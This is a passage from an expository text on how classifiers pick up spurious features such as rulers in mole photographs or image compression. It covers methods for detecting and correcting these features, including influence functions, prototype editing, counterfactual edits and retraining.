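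The examples in a cluster can also be correctly labelled but grouped by an irrelevant feature. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has learned to recognise dogs, foxes and wolves, with most of the dogs photographed on grass. The average embedding for "dog" then partly reflects the grass, so a cat on grass can be close enough to it that the network treats the cat as a familiar animal. The paper's method computes separate averages for the training pictures that the first averages misclassify, since these often have unusual backgrounds. Across several datasets, this improved detection of unfamiliar inputs by 4.7 percentage points over the next-best method.

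In a mole archive, the irrelevant feature could be a ruler that dermatologists mostly placed beside suspicious moles. A harmless mole photographed with a ruler might then have hundreds of close neighbours, nearly all correctly labelled malignant. The prediction that it is malignant would have high credibility, and the calibration set would not reveal the problem if dermatologists had used rulers the same way in those photographs.

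## Telling genuine support from spurious correlation

A classifier that relies on rulers can be exactly as accurate as one that relies on irregular borders, which are a recognised warning sign of melanoma. Both can cite real, correctly labelled photographs that they really used. This happens in the following invented archive of 100 malignant and 100 benign photographs. Of the malignant ones, 90 contain a ruler and 90 show an irregular border. Of the benign ones, 10 contain a ruler and 10 show an irregular border. Within each label the two features are independent, which gives these counts:

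| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler, irregular border | 81 | 1 |
| Ruler, smooth border | 9 | 9 |
| No ruler, irregular border | 9 | 9 |
| No ruler, smooth border | 1 | 81 |

A "ruler classifier" that labels every mole with a ruler malignant correctly classifies 180 of the 200 photographs. A "border classifier" that labels every mole with an irregular border malignant does equally well. Their labels differ on 36 photographs, in two groups of 18. Half of each group is malignant, so each classifier gets 18 of the 36 right. Using both features together would not raise accuracy above 90%, because nothing in the table distinguishes malignant from benign moles within those two groups.

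Suppose a new mole has a ruler beside it and a smooth border. Two voting classifiers use this archive and the weight exp(−*d*²). In the ruler classifier's embeddings, photographs with a ruler are at a squared distance of 4 from photographs without one, and the border makes no difference. In the border classifier's embeddings, photographs of moles with smooth borders are at a squared distance of 4 from the others, and the ruler makes no difference. The ruler classifier gives "malignant" a 0.89 share of the vote and cites moles with rulers, nine in ten of them malignant. The border classifier gives "malignant" a 0.11 share and cites moles with smooth borders, nine in ten of them benign. Both screens show the vote accurately, but if rulers have nothing to do with cancer, the photographs cited by the ruler classifier are a bad reason for its verdict.

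### Why more of the same data would not help

Swapping the words "ruler" and "irregular border" in the table would leave every count the same. A method that works only from these counts therefore has no basis for choosing between the two features, and a million more photographs in the same proportions would not change that. In real archives, one feature usually predicts better than the other, but it may be the wrong one. If staff had put rulers beside 95 of the malignant moles and only 5 of the benign ones, a search for the most predictive feature would choose the ruler.

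Real classifiers can tie in this way too. Laugel and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier on measurements of iris flowers. Both were right on 78% of held-out flowers, but they drew different boundaries, so they could give the same new flower different labels.

Holding the border constant doesn't reveal that the ruler is a spurious cue. Among moles with irregular borders, 81 of the 82 with a ruler are malignant, compared with 9 of the 18 without one. The ruler adds real information at this clinic, perhaps because dermatologists use one when a mole's colour or growth worries them, but that information disappears when patients start photographing their own moles at home.

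The answer has to come from outside the table, for example from knowledge of the subject. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, note that judging whether a feature is spurious takes domain expertise. A dermatologist knows that a ruler doesn't cause cancer, but other features are less clear. A reddish tint around a mole could come from inflamed skin or from the clinic's lamps.

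It can also help to change one feature and see whether the classifier's verdict changes. For example, someone can photograph the same mole with and without a ruler. The diagnosis is the same both times, so if the verdict changes, the classifier is relying on the ruler, which has no bearing on whether the label is right. This test is harder to apply to a mole's border, because nobody can smooth a real mole's border without changing other things about the mole.

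The remaining option is to test the classifiers on data from another source, though this shows only which pattern also holds there. Suppose a second clinic puts a ruler beside every mole, and half the moles are malignant. The ruler classifier would call them all malignant and be right about half the time, while the border classifier would still be right about 90% of the time. But if the second clinic used rulers as the first one does, the classifiers would tie again, and if its camera blurred the borders, the ruler classifier might even do better.

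### Compression that looked like anatomy

A person who looks at the cited photographs can see the rulers, but Hoffmann and colleagues built a case where the accidental feature is almost invisible. They picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and heavily compressed all the pictures of those species, as JPEG files at 20% quality. Then they trained ProtoPNet on these and the unaltered pictures of the other species. Something similar could happen by accident if the pictures of different species came from different sources.

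On compressed test pictures, ProtoPNet gave high similarity scores to bird parts that a person would also call similar. The scores dropped sharply on uncompressed versions of the same pictures, although people can hardly tell the two versions apart. The ranking often changed too, with different prototypes scoring highest.

Accuracy also dropped, as this table shows for three versions of ProtoPNet.

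| Image network | Test pictures compressed as in training (%) | Original test pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 |

The two test sets differ only in the pictures of the 100 compressed species, so the whole drop comes from those species. If they make up half of the test pictures, accuracy on them fell by 63 to 72 percentage points. ProtoPNet must also have used the birds' appearance, because compression alone cannot distinguish the 100 species from one another. But the similarity scores that were supposed to measure appearance depended on the compression, and a box around a bird's head cannot show a feature present everywhere in the picture.

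A normal accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The ResNet-18 version scored 80.2% on test pictures compressed the same way as its training pictures, while the same design trained and tested on uncompressed pictures scored 75.8%. Compression was a useful clue as long as the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures.

### What influential examples can reveal

A classifier learns an artefact from its training data, so the influential training examples might reveal it. Koh and Liang compared their dog-and-fish classifier, which used embeddings from the Inception network, with a support vector machine that compared pictures pixel by pixel. Both learned from 900 pictures of each animal. For a test picture of a clownfish that both models classified correctly, the researchers looked up the training pictures that helped each model most.

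For the pixel-based model, a training picture's influence shrank as its pixels became less like those of the test picture. Nearby fish mostly helped the prediction and nearby dogs mostly hurt it, much as in a nearest-neighbour vote. The two most helpful pictures resembled the test picture only superficially. With Inception, influence was much less related to pixel distance, and the two most helpful pictures shared the clownfish's distinctive markings. The comparison shows that two models can reach the same right answer for different reasons and that their influential examples can reflect the difference. However, it covers only one test picture, and a person had to recognise which likeness was superficial.

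Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, tried to measure an artefact. They trained BERT, a language model, on 10,000 pairs of sentences to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first. In such data, pairs that share many words are more often labelled "follows", so a model can do well by counting shared words. They tested it on pairs from HANS, a collection designed to catch models that do this. Every word of the second sentence there also appears in the first, but the second sentence follows only half the time.

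BERT correctly classified "The secretary encouraged the manager" as following from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". The most supportive training examples included a sentence paired with an exact copy of itself, and "Inverse price caps" paired with "Inward caps on price". The two halves of each pair share most of their words, but neither pair involves a change between active and passive verbs. A heat map over single words could not have shown this, because overlap is a relation between two sentences.

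For each test pair, Han and colleagues plotted every training example's word overlap against its influence and fitted a quadratic curve. If the most influential examples, helpful or harmful, have the most overlap, the curve is U-shaped and its quadratic coefficient is positive. The average coefficient was 0.00328 for HANS pairs that BERT labelled "follows" and 0.00330 for those it labelled "does not follow". Overlap therefore seemed to matter equally for both answers. For 50 ordinary pairs, the coefficient was only 0.00065.

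Han and colleagues also edited HANS pairs by adding "not" to the second sentence, so that it no longer followed from the first. The coefficient for negation rose from −1.13 to 0.27, and the coefficient for overlap fell from 3.05 to 0.53. They conclude that the two artefacts compete. But the edit also reduced the overlap itself. Changing "the lawyers saw the professor" to "the lawyers did not see the professor", for example, adds three words that the first sentence doesn't contain, so the overlap drops from 100% to 57%.

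The influence scores passed a basic check. Removing the most helpful tenth of the training examples and retraining lowered BERT's confidence by 11.6% on average, while removing a random tenth had almost no effect. Han and colleagues still warn that finding an artefact in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it. Even "necessary" seems too strong, because a classifier can rely on a feature that many of its most influential examples lack. In the nine-mole model, smooth benign moles influenced the verdict as much as ragged malignant ones did.

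### Artefacts that nobody suspects

Han and colleagues knew about word overlap before they started, but Adebayo and colleagues asked what happens when the investigator has no such suspicion. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they planted an artefact in one category of the training pictures: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model had picked up the artefact, they added it to pictures that the model had placed in other categories and counted how many switched to the artefact's category. They called a model spurious if more than 85% switched and normal if fewer than 10% did.

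Influence functions worked fairly well when the test picture contained the artefact. More of the top-ranked training pictures contained the artefact in spurious models than in normal ones, even when the artefact was the blur. When the test picture did not contain the artefact, a statistical comparison of the top-ranked pictures' categories found no difference between spurious and normal models. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise choosing a test input that contains the suspected artefact, but only someone who already suspects one can do this. They also warn that top-ranked examples from the right category can give false confidence, since spurious models rank such examples highly too.

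They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants were told about possible artefacts. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
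|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for chosen concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who saw influential examples rated the spurious model lower than those who saw only predictions. But they rated the normal model just as low, so the examples seem to have made them more cautious in general without helping them tell the models apart. Only participants who saw scores for chosen concepts and knew about the possible artefacts rejected the spurious model.

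Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations do contain the information but people often can't see it. For each artefact, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on pictures of simple shapes. They also trained a separate program to guess from an explanation which kind of model had produced it. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the explanations were influential examples found by TracIn, the program was right 80% to 89% of the time on one collection of pictures and 68% to 87% on another. It did better than chance even on pictures that didn't contain the artefact or belong to its category.

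This is good evidence that an artefact leaves traces throughout a model, but it doesn't give a hospital a working detector. The program learned from 140 models that the researchers had deliberately made spurious or normal, separately for each artefact. To train such a program, a hospital would already have to suspect a particular artefact so that it knew which one to plant.

### A procedure for testing a suspected feature

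Someone who doubts a set of citations can work through four steps:

1. Look for what the cited examples share with the new input, and check how common that feature is in the rest of the archive.
2. Find inputs in which the candidate features disagree, and see which feature the predictions follow.
3. Edit the suspected feature out of some inputs and into others, and see whether the predictions change.
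4. Retrain the classifier without the feature and compare its predictions with the original ones.

The comparison with the archive matters because features that occur together in the data also occur together in the citations. Suppose the border classifier is given a photograph of a mole with an irregular border beside a ruler, and it cites five photographs chosen at random from the 100 with irregular borders. Of those 100, 82 contain a ruler, so there is a 36% chance that all five cited photographs do, even though the classifier ignores rulers. Five rulers out of five are therefore only weak evidence, however convincing to a dermatologist, that the classifier relies on rulers.

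Citations are much stronger evidence when the features disagree. For a mole with a ruler and a smooth border, the border classifier picks its citations from the 100 photographs with smooth borders, of which only 18 contain a ruler. The chance that all five cited photographs contain a ruler is about 1 in 9,000, while the ruler classifier would cite five such photographs every time. The two classifiers also give different verdicts, so a builder who has the 36 photographs where the features disagree can tell them apart without seeing any citations.

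Photographs that show a ruler or an irregular border, but not both, may be rare, and a tidy archive is especially likely to lack them. If every malignant mole in the archive had both features and no benign mole had either, the builder would have to take new photographs or edit old ones to test which feature the classifier relies on.

### Finding the region inside a training photograph

Five cited photographs can share a lot, including the lighting, the part of the body, the skin tone and the ruler, so it would help to know which part of each photograph mattered. Koh and Liang identified the feature that mattered in their hospital data, where four children caused the model's errors. This was not clear from the model's weights, since 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. But when the researchers calculated how each feature of the four children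 contributed to their influence, the "child" feature stood out.

The same idea works on text. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) describes methods that highlight the important words inside influential training examples. In a small user study, practitioners looking for a planted artefact did best with this kind of explanation. The paper's main caveat is that the methods need a "good" validation set. If the validation examples contain the same artefact as the training data, it will cause few validation errors to trace.

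Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, extend the idea to photographs. They start with the comparison of gradient directions that Hanawa and colleagues recommended, and calculate how sensitive its score is to each pixel of the training picture:

map = ∇ₓ cos(∇*L*(new), ∇*L*(*z*))

Here *x* stands for the pixels of training picture *z*, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Raw maps are noisy, so the method averages the maps from about 50 copies of the training picture, each with random noise added.

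The part of a training photograph that the map highlights depends on the new picture. If the training photograph shows a person with a dog, the map highlights the person when the new picture is of a person and the dog when the new picture is of a dog. When the network mistook a sheep for a dog, one of the most harmful training photographs showed a dog and a sheep together, and the map highlighted the dog.

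Bacha and George tested the maps on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures. For each, they took the 20 most helpful pictures from a set the network had not trained on. They kept only some of the pixels in each helpful picture, replaced the rest with the average colour, and trained the network for one step on the result. The table gives the average change in the penalty on the test picture; negative numbers are improvements.

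| Pixels kept | Most influential pixels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The highlighted pixels did better than random ones, and the difference was statistically significant when up to 60% of the pixels were kept. It is a little odd that keeping 10% of the pixels helped twice as much as keeping 20%. This may be because mostly grey pictures are unlike anything in normal training. The test also measures what the network would learn next from pictures it had not seen, rather than what it had already learned.

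A planted shortcut gives more direct evidence. Bacha and George added a red square to the bottom right corner of sheep photographs, then trained a network to separate sheep from cows. The network often labelled sheep without the square as cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM, a standard method for highlighting the important parts of a new picture, highlighted the sheep. It could not have highlighted the missing square. The most influential training photographs showed sheep with the square, and a map of the important parts of one such photograph highlighted the square.

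They repeated the test with dogs, ships and cars, adding a coloured square to between 0% and 100% of the dog pictures. As that proportion rose, the network more often labelled a ship with a square as a dog, and more of the brightest tenth of the map fell inside the square.

These are favourable conditions, since a coloured square in a fixed corner is easy to locate and easy for a person to recognise. A ruler in a mole photograph is fairly similar. A map of pixels can't show JPEG compression or a blurred background well, because they cover most or all of the picture. The networks were also fairly small. Even if a map clearly highlighted a mole's border, the dermatologist could not tell from it whether the border is good evidence.

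*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) looks for shared regions in the new pictures instead of using training examples. The method compares heat maps from three models: the classifier under investigation, a model trained to detect the suspected attribute, and a reference model trained on data in which the attribute is roughly balanced. If the classifier's heat map highlights the same regions as the attribute detector's, beyond what the reference model would explain, those regions count as evidence of a shortcut. A program then groups pictures with similar patterns.

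Achara and colleagues tried this on five collections, including photographs of skin lesions, and found several patterns within a single collection. Some groups had higher error rates, so an inspector could start with those. The method needs a label for the suspected attribute and enough balanced data for the reference model. A perfectly balanced set from the ruler archive would use only 40 of the 200 photographs, ten for each combination of ruler and diagnosis.

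### Editing the feature out

The hospital can paint over the ruler in some photographs, paste one into others, and measure how often the classifier's verdict switches, the same measure Adebayo and colleagues used to confirm their artefacts. If pasting in a ruler turns most "benign" verdicts into "malignant", the classifier relies on rulers. As a control, the hospital can paste an object of similar size and colour in the same place, since the classifier may be reacting to any foreign object. An edited photograph can also land in a region with no training examples, and Laugel and colleagues showed that a classifier's label there may itself be an artefact.

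*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this kind of test for text. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes rules about surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. One rule returns true when more than half of the words in the shorter sentence also occur in the other. The program keeps rules that are statistically associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, this left 10 of 625 candidate rules.

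An association between a pattern and a label in the data doesn't show that a classifier uses the pattern. UNMASK therefore tests the classifier on examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. If the classifier predicts the associated label unusually often on these examples, the rule that detects the pattern goes on to the editing stage, where a language model rewrites an example to remove the pattern but keep the example's meaning. The rule's code checks that the pattern is gone, a second language model checks that the correct label has not changed, and the program measures how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

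Nine of the ten rules passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a related model trained more thoroughly. The table shows four of the rules. The odds ratio is the odds of the associated label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when the pattern is absent.

| Pattern | Odds ratio | Average fall in probability (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | 3.49 | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
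| Negation in the second sentence | 2.86 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first sentence, "no" or "none" in the second | 5.39 | 6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | 10.01 | 7.4 | No | No |

The results for RoBERTa are the best argument for testing the model as well as the data. BERT and RoBERTa learned from the same sentences, but BERT picked up three patterns that RoBERTa did not. Ravuru and Srivastava also cite the last row as proof that a strong association need not affect the classifier. That is doubtful, because the average fall was larger than for two patterns that passed. The pattern also occurs in only 1% of the examples with its label, so the test may have had too few cases.

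On film reviews, UNMASK found patterns such as "contains a strongly negative adjective", but none of the 13 it could test passed. This makes sense because the edits kept each review's sentiment, and a classifier that responds to negative wording in general should give the same answer after one negative word replaces another. The test can therefore distinguish reliance on a particular surface pattern from reliance on the meaning the pattern usually expresses.

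That distinction depends on the quality of the edits. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 left the correct label unchanged, so a small part of the measured effects may be legitimate responses to a change in the correct label. The edits can also alter other properties of the text. When several suspected patterns occurred in the same example, the editor usually removed them together, so the measured fall is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern.

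UNMASK can find only patterns that someone could write as a rule, so it would miss a difference in style or topic. A passing result shows that the classifier uses a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether it should. On a collection of online comments, derogatory words such as "idiot" had the largest effect, and removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by about 67 points. Ravuru and Srivastava list these words among the spurious features, along with mentions of race and religion, but most moderators would count an insult as good evidence that a comment is toxic.

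A dermatologist can easily judge whether editing a ruler in a photo of a mole would change the diagnosis, but may find it difficult to judge this for a patch of colour. A dermatologist who isn't sure can't use the edit to decide whether the evidence is genuine.

### Retraining without the feature

Editing the new photograph tests the existing classifier. To test whether the classification has support besides the ruler, the hospital can remove the rulers from every photograph and retrain. The retrained classifier should still label a mole with an irregular border malignant, but it should label a mole with a smooth border benign if the earlier "malignant" label depended on the ruler.

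A black rectangle over each ruler would be a new clue that predicts malignancy exactly as well as the ruler did, so the hospital should cover or crop out the same area in every photograph, with or without a ruler. If the hospital uses a voting classifier, it has to retrain the embedding network as well as edit the stored photographs.

When a feature can't be removed, breaking its link with the label has much the same effect. Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNet again, compressing each training picture with probability one half, regardless of species. With ResNet-18, accuracy was 76.3% on the original test pictures and 74.7% when the same 100 species as before were compressed. The earlier 35-point gap nearly vanished, which confirms that it came from the link between compression and species. Compression also affected the match scores less than before, but it still had some effect.

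The retrained classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether the hospital removed the right feature. In the invented archive, a classifier trained without rulers would label 90% of the photographs correctly, and so would one trained with the rulers kept and all the borders blurred.

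## Correcting a classifier whose cited evidence is bad

A dermatologist who discovers that a classifier cites photographs because they contain rulers can ask for several repairs. The smallest changes one entry in the archive and takes seconds, while the largest retrains the whole network. A small repair can change which photographs appear on the screen without fixing the fault, so the hospital needs to know which part of the classifier each repair changes.

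### Correcting or deleting a stored example

In a voting classifier, correcting a wrong label changes the result more than deleting the example. In the earlier vote among five moles, deleting the second-nearest mole left "malignant" ahead with a share of 0.53. If a pathologist re-examines that mole and finds it was benign, relabelling it moves its weight to "benign", and the malignant share falls to 0.39. Deletion makes more sense when nobody can establish the right label, or when a patient withdraws consent.

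The hospital can also keep an example but reduce its weight, since an example that misleads some votes may still be useful in others. When Geirhos and colleagues did this to unreliable ImageNet examples, accuracy rose by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.1 when they deleted the examples.

These edits don't change the embedding network, which may have been trained on the same photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore suggest training the network on public photographs and keeping private ones only in the memory.

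Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Models Designed to Forget*, measured what remained after deletion. They used about 10,000 pictures of skin lesions in seven categories and deleted a random tenth of the training pictures from each system's memory. They also ran an attack that uses a model's confidence to predict whether the model was trained on a picture. An attack score of 50 is no better than chance.

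| System | Accuracy on deleted pictures (%) | Same, after retraining without them (%) | Attack score after deletion | Accuracy on new pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained classifier combined with a memory | 100.0 | 75.5 | 61.5 | 76.3 |
| Nearest-neighbour vote with an outside network | 74.8 | – | 49.9 | 74.6 |
| MUNKEY | 84.1 | 80.1 | 52.2 | 81.1 |

The normally trained classifier still classified every deleted picture correctly, because its weights had been trained on them. The vote handled deleted pictures like any others, because its embedding network had been trained on other data.

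MUNKEY, the system that Laguna and colleagues propose, stores a learned list of numbers for each training picture outside the network. During training, the network sometimes receives only the picture and sometimes only the list, which encourages it to keep the details of individual pictures in the lists. To classify a new picture, MUNKEY retrieves the lists of the four nearest stored pictures. Deleting a list takes almost no time. The remaining gap of four points suggests that the weights still hold some trace of the deleted pictures. MUNKEY's citations are also harder to check than a count of labels, because a network combines each list with the new picture instead of taking a vote.

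An ordinary network can also retrieve the same neighbours after being made to forget. *Erase at the Core* (2026) shows this with a picture of a Rottweiler. After a forgetting method called DELETE changed the network's outputs, a search of the embeddings returned the same five pictures as before, in a different order. A network retrained from scratch ranked a different picture first. This is only one example, but it shows how a hospital could correct a classifier's verdict and still display the old evidence.

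### Forbidding a prototype

A prototype that matches rulers affects every picture with a ruler, so removing it can do more than deleting a single photograph. ProtoPDebug, which Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, built for ProtoPNet, works in rounds:

1. For each prototype, the program shows a person the training pictures that match it best.
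2. The person marks matches that depend on an artefact, and can also mark good ones to keep.
3. The program cuts out the marked regions and stores their embeddings in a "forbidden" or "keep" list.
4. Further training penalises each class for its prototypes' closest match to a forbidden region, and rewards matches to the regions worth keeping.
5. The person inspects the new prototypes, and the process repeats until none looks wrong.

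The list of forbidden features stays in effect, which makes the network less likely to learn the same artefact again. A person can also forbid a feature for only some classes, since snow might be reasonable evidence for "winter" but not for "wolf".

Bontempelli and colleagues first tested this on five bird species. They added coloured squares to the training pictures of three species, a different colour for each, and left the test pictures clean. After someone had marked one example of each square, ProtoPDebug did as well as a ProtoPNet trained without squares. An earlier method, which needs a person to outline the relevant pixels, did worse even with outlines for every training picture.

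Natural backgrounds were harder to correct for. On five species that ProtoPNet recognised partly by their surroundings, the average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.62. More than half of that gain came from one species, and another got slightly worse. Some corrections also led the network to a new shortcut. For one species, when the person forbade the use of tree branches as evidence, the network started using a chain instead.

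In the most realistic test, Bontempelli and colleagues trained the classifier to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays and tested it on X-rays from other collections, where the original artefacts were less likely to help. Over several rounds of correction, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54. That is a large improvement, but the classifier may still be poor. If the score is for the COVID label, answering "COVID" for all 1,744 test X-rays would get 0.51.

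### Removing a prototype or pushing it elsewhere

In *But that's not why* (2022), Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues compared two ways of dealing with bad prototypes. They trained ProtoPNet on the 200 bird species and found that, on average, 206 of its 2,000 prototypes came from patches that didn't touch the bird. They used outlines of the birds to simulate a person rejecting these prototypes.

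Switching the bad prototypes off and retraining the last layer changed accuracy from 77.8% to 77.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. The alternative was a training penalty that pushes all prototypes away from the rejected ones. After one round, between 38 and 77 prototypes still lay outside the bird, all on patches they had not used before. Eliminating them took five rounds and about 350 simulated clicks. Accuracy ended at 74.9%, but the number of prototypes with at least three quarters of their patch on the bird rose from 1,077 to 1,583.

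The lost accuracy isn't necessarily a fault. The test pictures have the same kinds of background as the training pictures, so a classifier that stops using backgrounds loses a clue that works on this test. Switching prototypes off may have reduced accuracy so little partly because the network stayed fixed. A patch embedding on the bird can still contain information about the branch behind it, as the experiments on spatial misalignment showed.

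Removing prototypes can also shift the classifier's reliance to others. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, describe a system, Proto-RSet, that keeps the image network and prototypes fixed and searches for other last-layer weights that fit the training data about equally well. Near the best weights *w\**, it treats the training penalty as a bowl, so the acceptable weights *w* are those for which

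½ (*w* − *w\**)ᵀ *H* (*w* − *w\**) ≤ extra penalty allowed

where *H* is the Hessian. Removing a prototype means requiring its weight to be zero. If no acceptable set of weights meets that requirement, the program says so. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another. If the two had matched the same ruler, the classifier would have gone on using rulers under a different prototype.

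Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training pictures of 100 bird species and asked 31 people without special training to remove the prototypes that focused on the squares. Each person removed 81 prototypes on average. The table compares four ways of removing those prototypes.

| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in validation accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 |
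| Retrain the last layer with a penalty on removed prototypes | 8.4 | −0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 |

ProtoPDebug's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points. Retraining with a penalty was more consistent, but in separate tests it let prototypes that were supposed to be removed regain some weight. Proto-RSet keeps the weights of removed prototypes at zero.

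In a skin-cancer classifier with 21 prototypes, Donnelly and colleagues found ten that either missed the lesion or repeated another prototype. They used Proto-RSet to remove nine, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The method indicated that the tenth, which also seemed to depend on an artefact, could not be removed without a serious loss of accuracy. When the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

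They present the warning as protection against an unreasonable request, but it could equally mean that the classifier depends heavily on an artefact. A prototype that matched rulers would also be hard to remove if rulers predicted the label throughout the data. In that case the hospital needs different data, and keeping the prototype to protect the classifier's accuracy would be a mistake.

### Splitting a prototype that mixes two features

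Sometimes one prototype matches both rulers and irregular borders, so removing it would discard good evidence along with the bad. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) presents YoursProtoP, a system that can split such a prototype. It builds on PIP-Net, where each prototype is one number in a patch embedding.

The program duplicates the part of the network that computes this number. A person then sorts the prototype's best-matching patches into two groups, or the program groups them by similarity. Training adjusts only the two copies, so that each responds to one group and neither responds much to unrelated patches. The program then fits new last-layer weights for both copies.

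On the 200 bird species, splitting ten prototypes raised purity from 0.84 to 0.90 and left accuracy unchanged at 84.3%. Purity is the share of a prototype's best matches that show its most common body part. On FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits increased, so it makes sense to split only the prototypes that cause problems.

Michalski and colleagues also asked 54 people to split prototypes for birds, cars or pets. The participants judged 80% to 88% of the resulting prototypes more consistent than the originals. For pets, two people agreed on how to sort the patches only about half the time, perhaps because those prototypes mixed more than two features.

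Splitting doesn't stop the classifier from using either feature. The hospital would still have to forbid the one that matches rulers, and Michalski and colleagues did not test splitting and forbidding together.

### Breaking the link in the data

The hospital could add photographs of benign moles with rulers to the ruler archive. Of the moles photographed with a ruler, 90 are malignant and 10 are benign, so adding 80 benign ones would balance the group. The ruler classifier would then give "malignant" a share of about 0.50 for any mole beside a ruler. But its embeddings would still ignore the mole's border, so it would be guessing instead of making confident errors. The hospital would have to retrain the embedding to make the classifier use borders.

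Even after the 80 additions, the data is too unbalanced for retraining. Rulers appear beside 90% of the malignant moles and only half of the benign ones, so a network would still learn to treat a ruler as some evidence of malignancy. Breaking the link by adding only benign photographs with rulers would take 800 of them instead of 80. Photographing every new mole twice, with and without a ruler, is much more efficient, because in those pairs the ruler carries no information about the diagnosis.

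Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment with randomly compressed pictures, described earlier, is good evidence that breaking such a link works. But it works only for an artefact that someone has identified, and it doesn't correct wrong labels. Because all the distances change, the hospital also has to recompute every stored embedding and calibration score and inspect the prototypes again.

An embedding network trained on other data avoids learning the archive's artefacts, but may be less suited to moles. A compromise is to train the network on a small part of the archive and keep the rest only in memory. When Laguna and colleagues trained MUNKEY's search network on a fifth of the skin pictures, accuracy on new pictures was 74.4%, compared with 80.6% for a large network trained on ImageNet. The pictures used for training would have to come from patients who agreed to permanent use.

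### Disputing the cited cases

Suppose a hospital refuses a patient a biopsy because a voting classifier labelled her mole "benign". If she can see the cited photographs, she can dispute specific evidence. One of the moles may have turned out to be malignant, or the photographs may resemble hers only because the same lamp lit them all. The hospital can then correct the archive and repeat the vote. Su and colleagues designed wrapper boxes partly to let people dispute decisions in this way. Their removal sets show how much of the training data a person would have to discredit to change a decision.

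Changing the classifier's answer can require correcting hundreds of training examples, so a patient could prove every cited photograph wrong and still get the same answer. She would do better to look for a flaw that affects many examples at once, such as a clinic's incorrect records for a whole type of mole.

She may not be allowed to see the photographs. Su and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of this kind can't be used when the training data are private, and Bontempelli and colleagues warn that showing people what a model has learned can leak private information. An independent doctor could inspect the cited cases for her, but she would have to trust the doctor's account of them.

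The embedding is the hardest part to dispute. A patient may accept every label and still ask why these moles were the nearest to theirs, and nobody can answer that in words. Su and colleagues acknowledge that a different model or training procedure could also change a decision, and that people would find those choices harder to contest.

A hospital can't accept every objection either. Bontempelli and colleagues point out that malicious feedback could corrupt a model, so someone has to verify a correction before it affects other patients.

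### Checking that the repair worked

The hospital should test a repair by comparing accuracy before and after it on cases where the artefact suggests the wrong label. In a held-out set with the same proportions as the ruler archive, these cases would be the 10 benign moles with a ruler and the 10 malignant moles without one. Overall accuracy is a poor test because the artefact may have been raising it.

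| Classifier | Ruler points the right way, 180 moles (%) | Ruler points the wrong way, 20 moles (%) | All 200 moles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses rulers | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Uses borders | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Uses rulers in reverse | 0 | 100 | 10 |

A successful repair would change the classifier's results from those in the first row to those in the second. Accuracy on the 20 difficult moles would rise from 0% to 90%, while overall accuracy would stay the same. The hospital also needs to test the repair on the other 180 moles, because a repair that overcorrected, as in the last row, would look perfect on the difficult ones alone.

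Twenty moles are too few to measure accuracy precisely. With 18 right out of 20, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 70% to 99%. The hospital should collect more such cases, keep them out of the repair, and report accuracy on the two kinds separately, because an error on a malignant mole without a ruler is a missed cancer.

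## Whether cited examples help people judge predictions

A citation can report a calculation faithfully and still be useless to the dermatologist who reads it. Researchers measure its usefulness in at least five ways:

- *Simulation*: how well people predict what the classifier will say.
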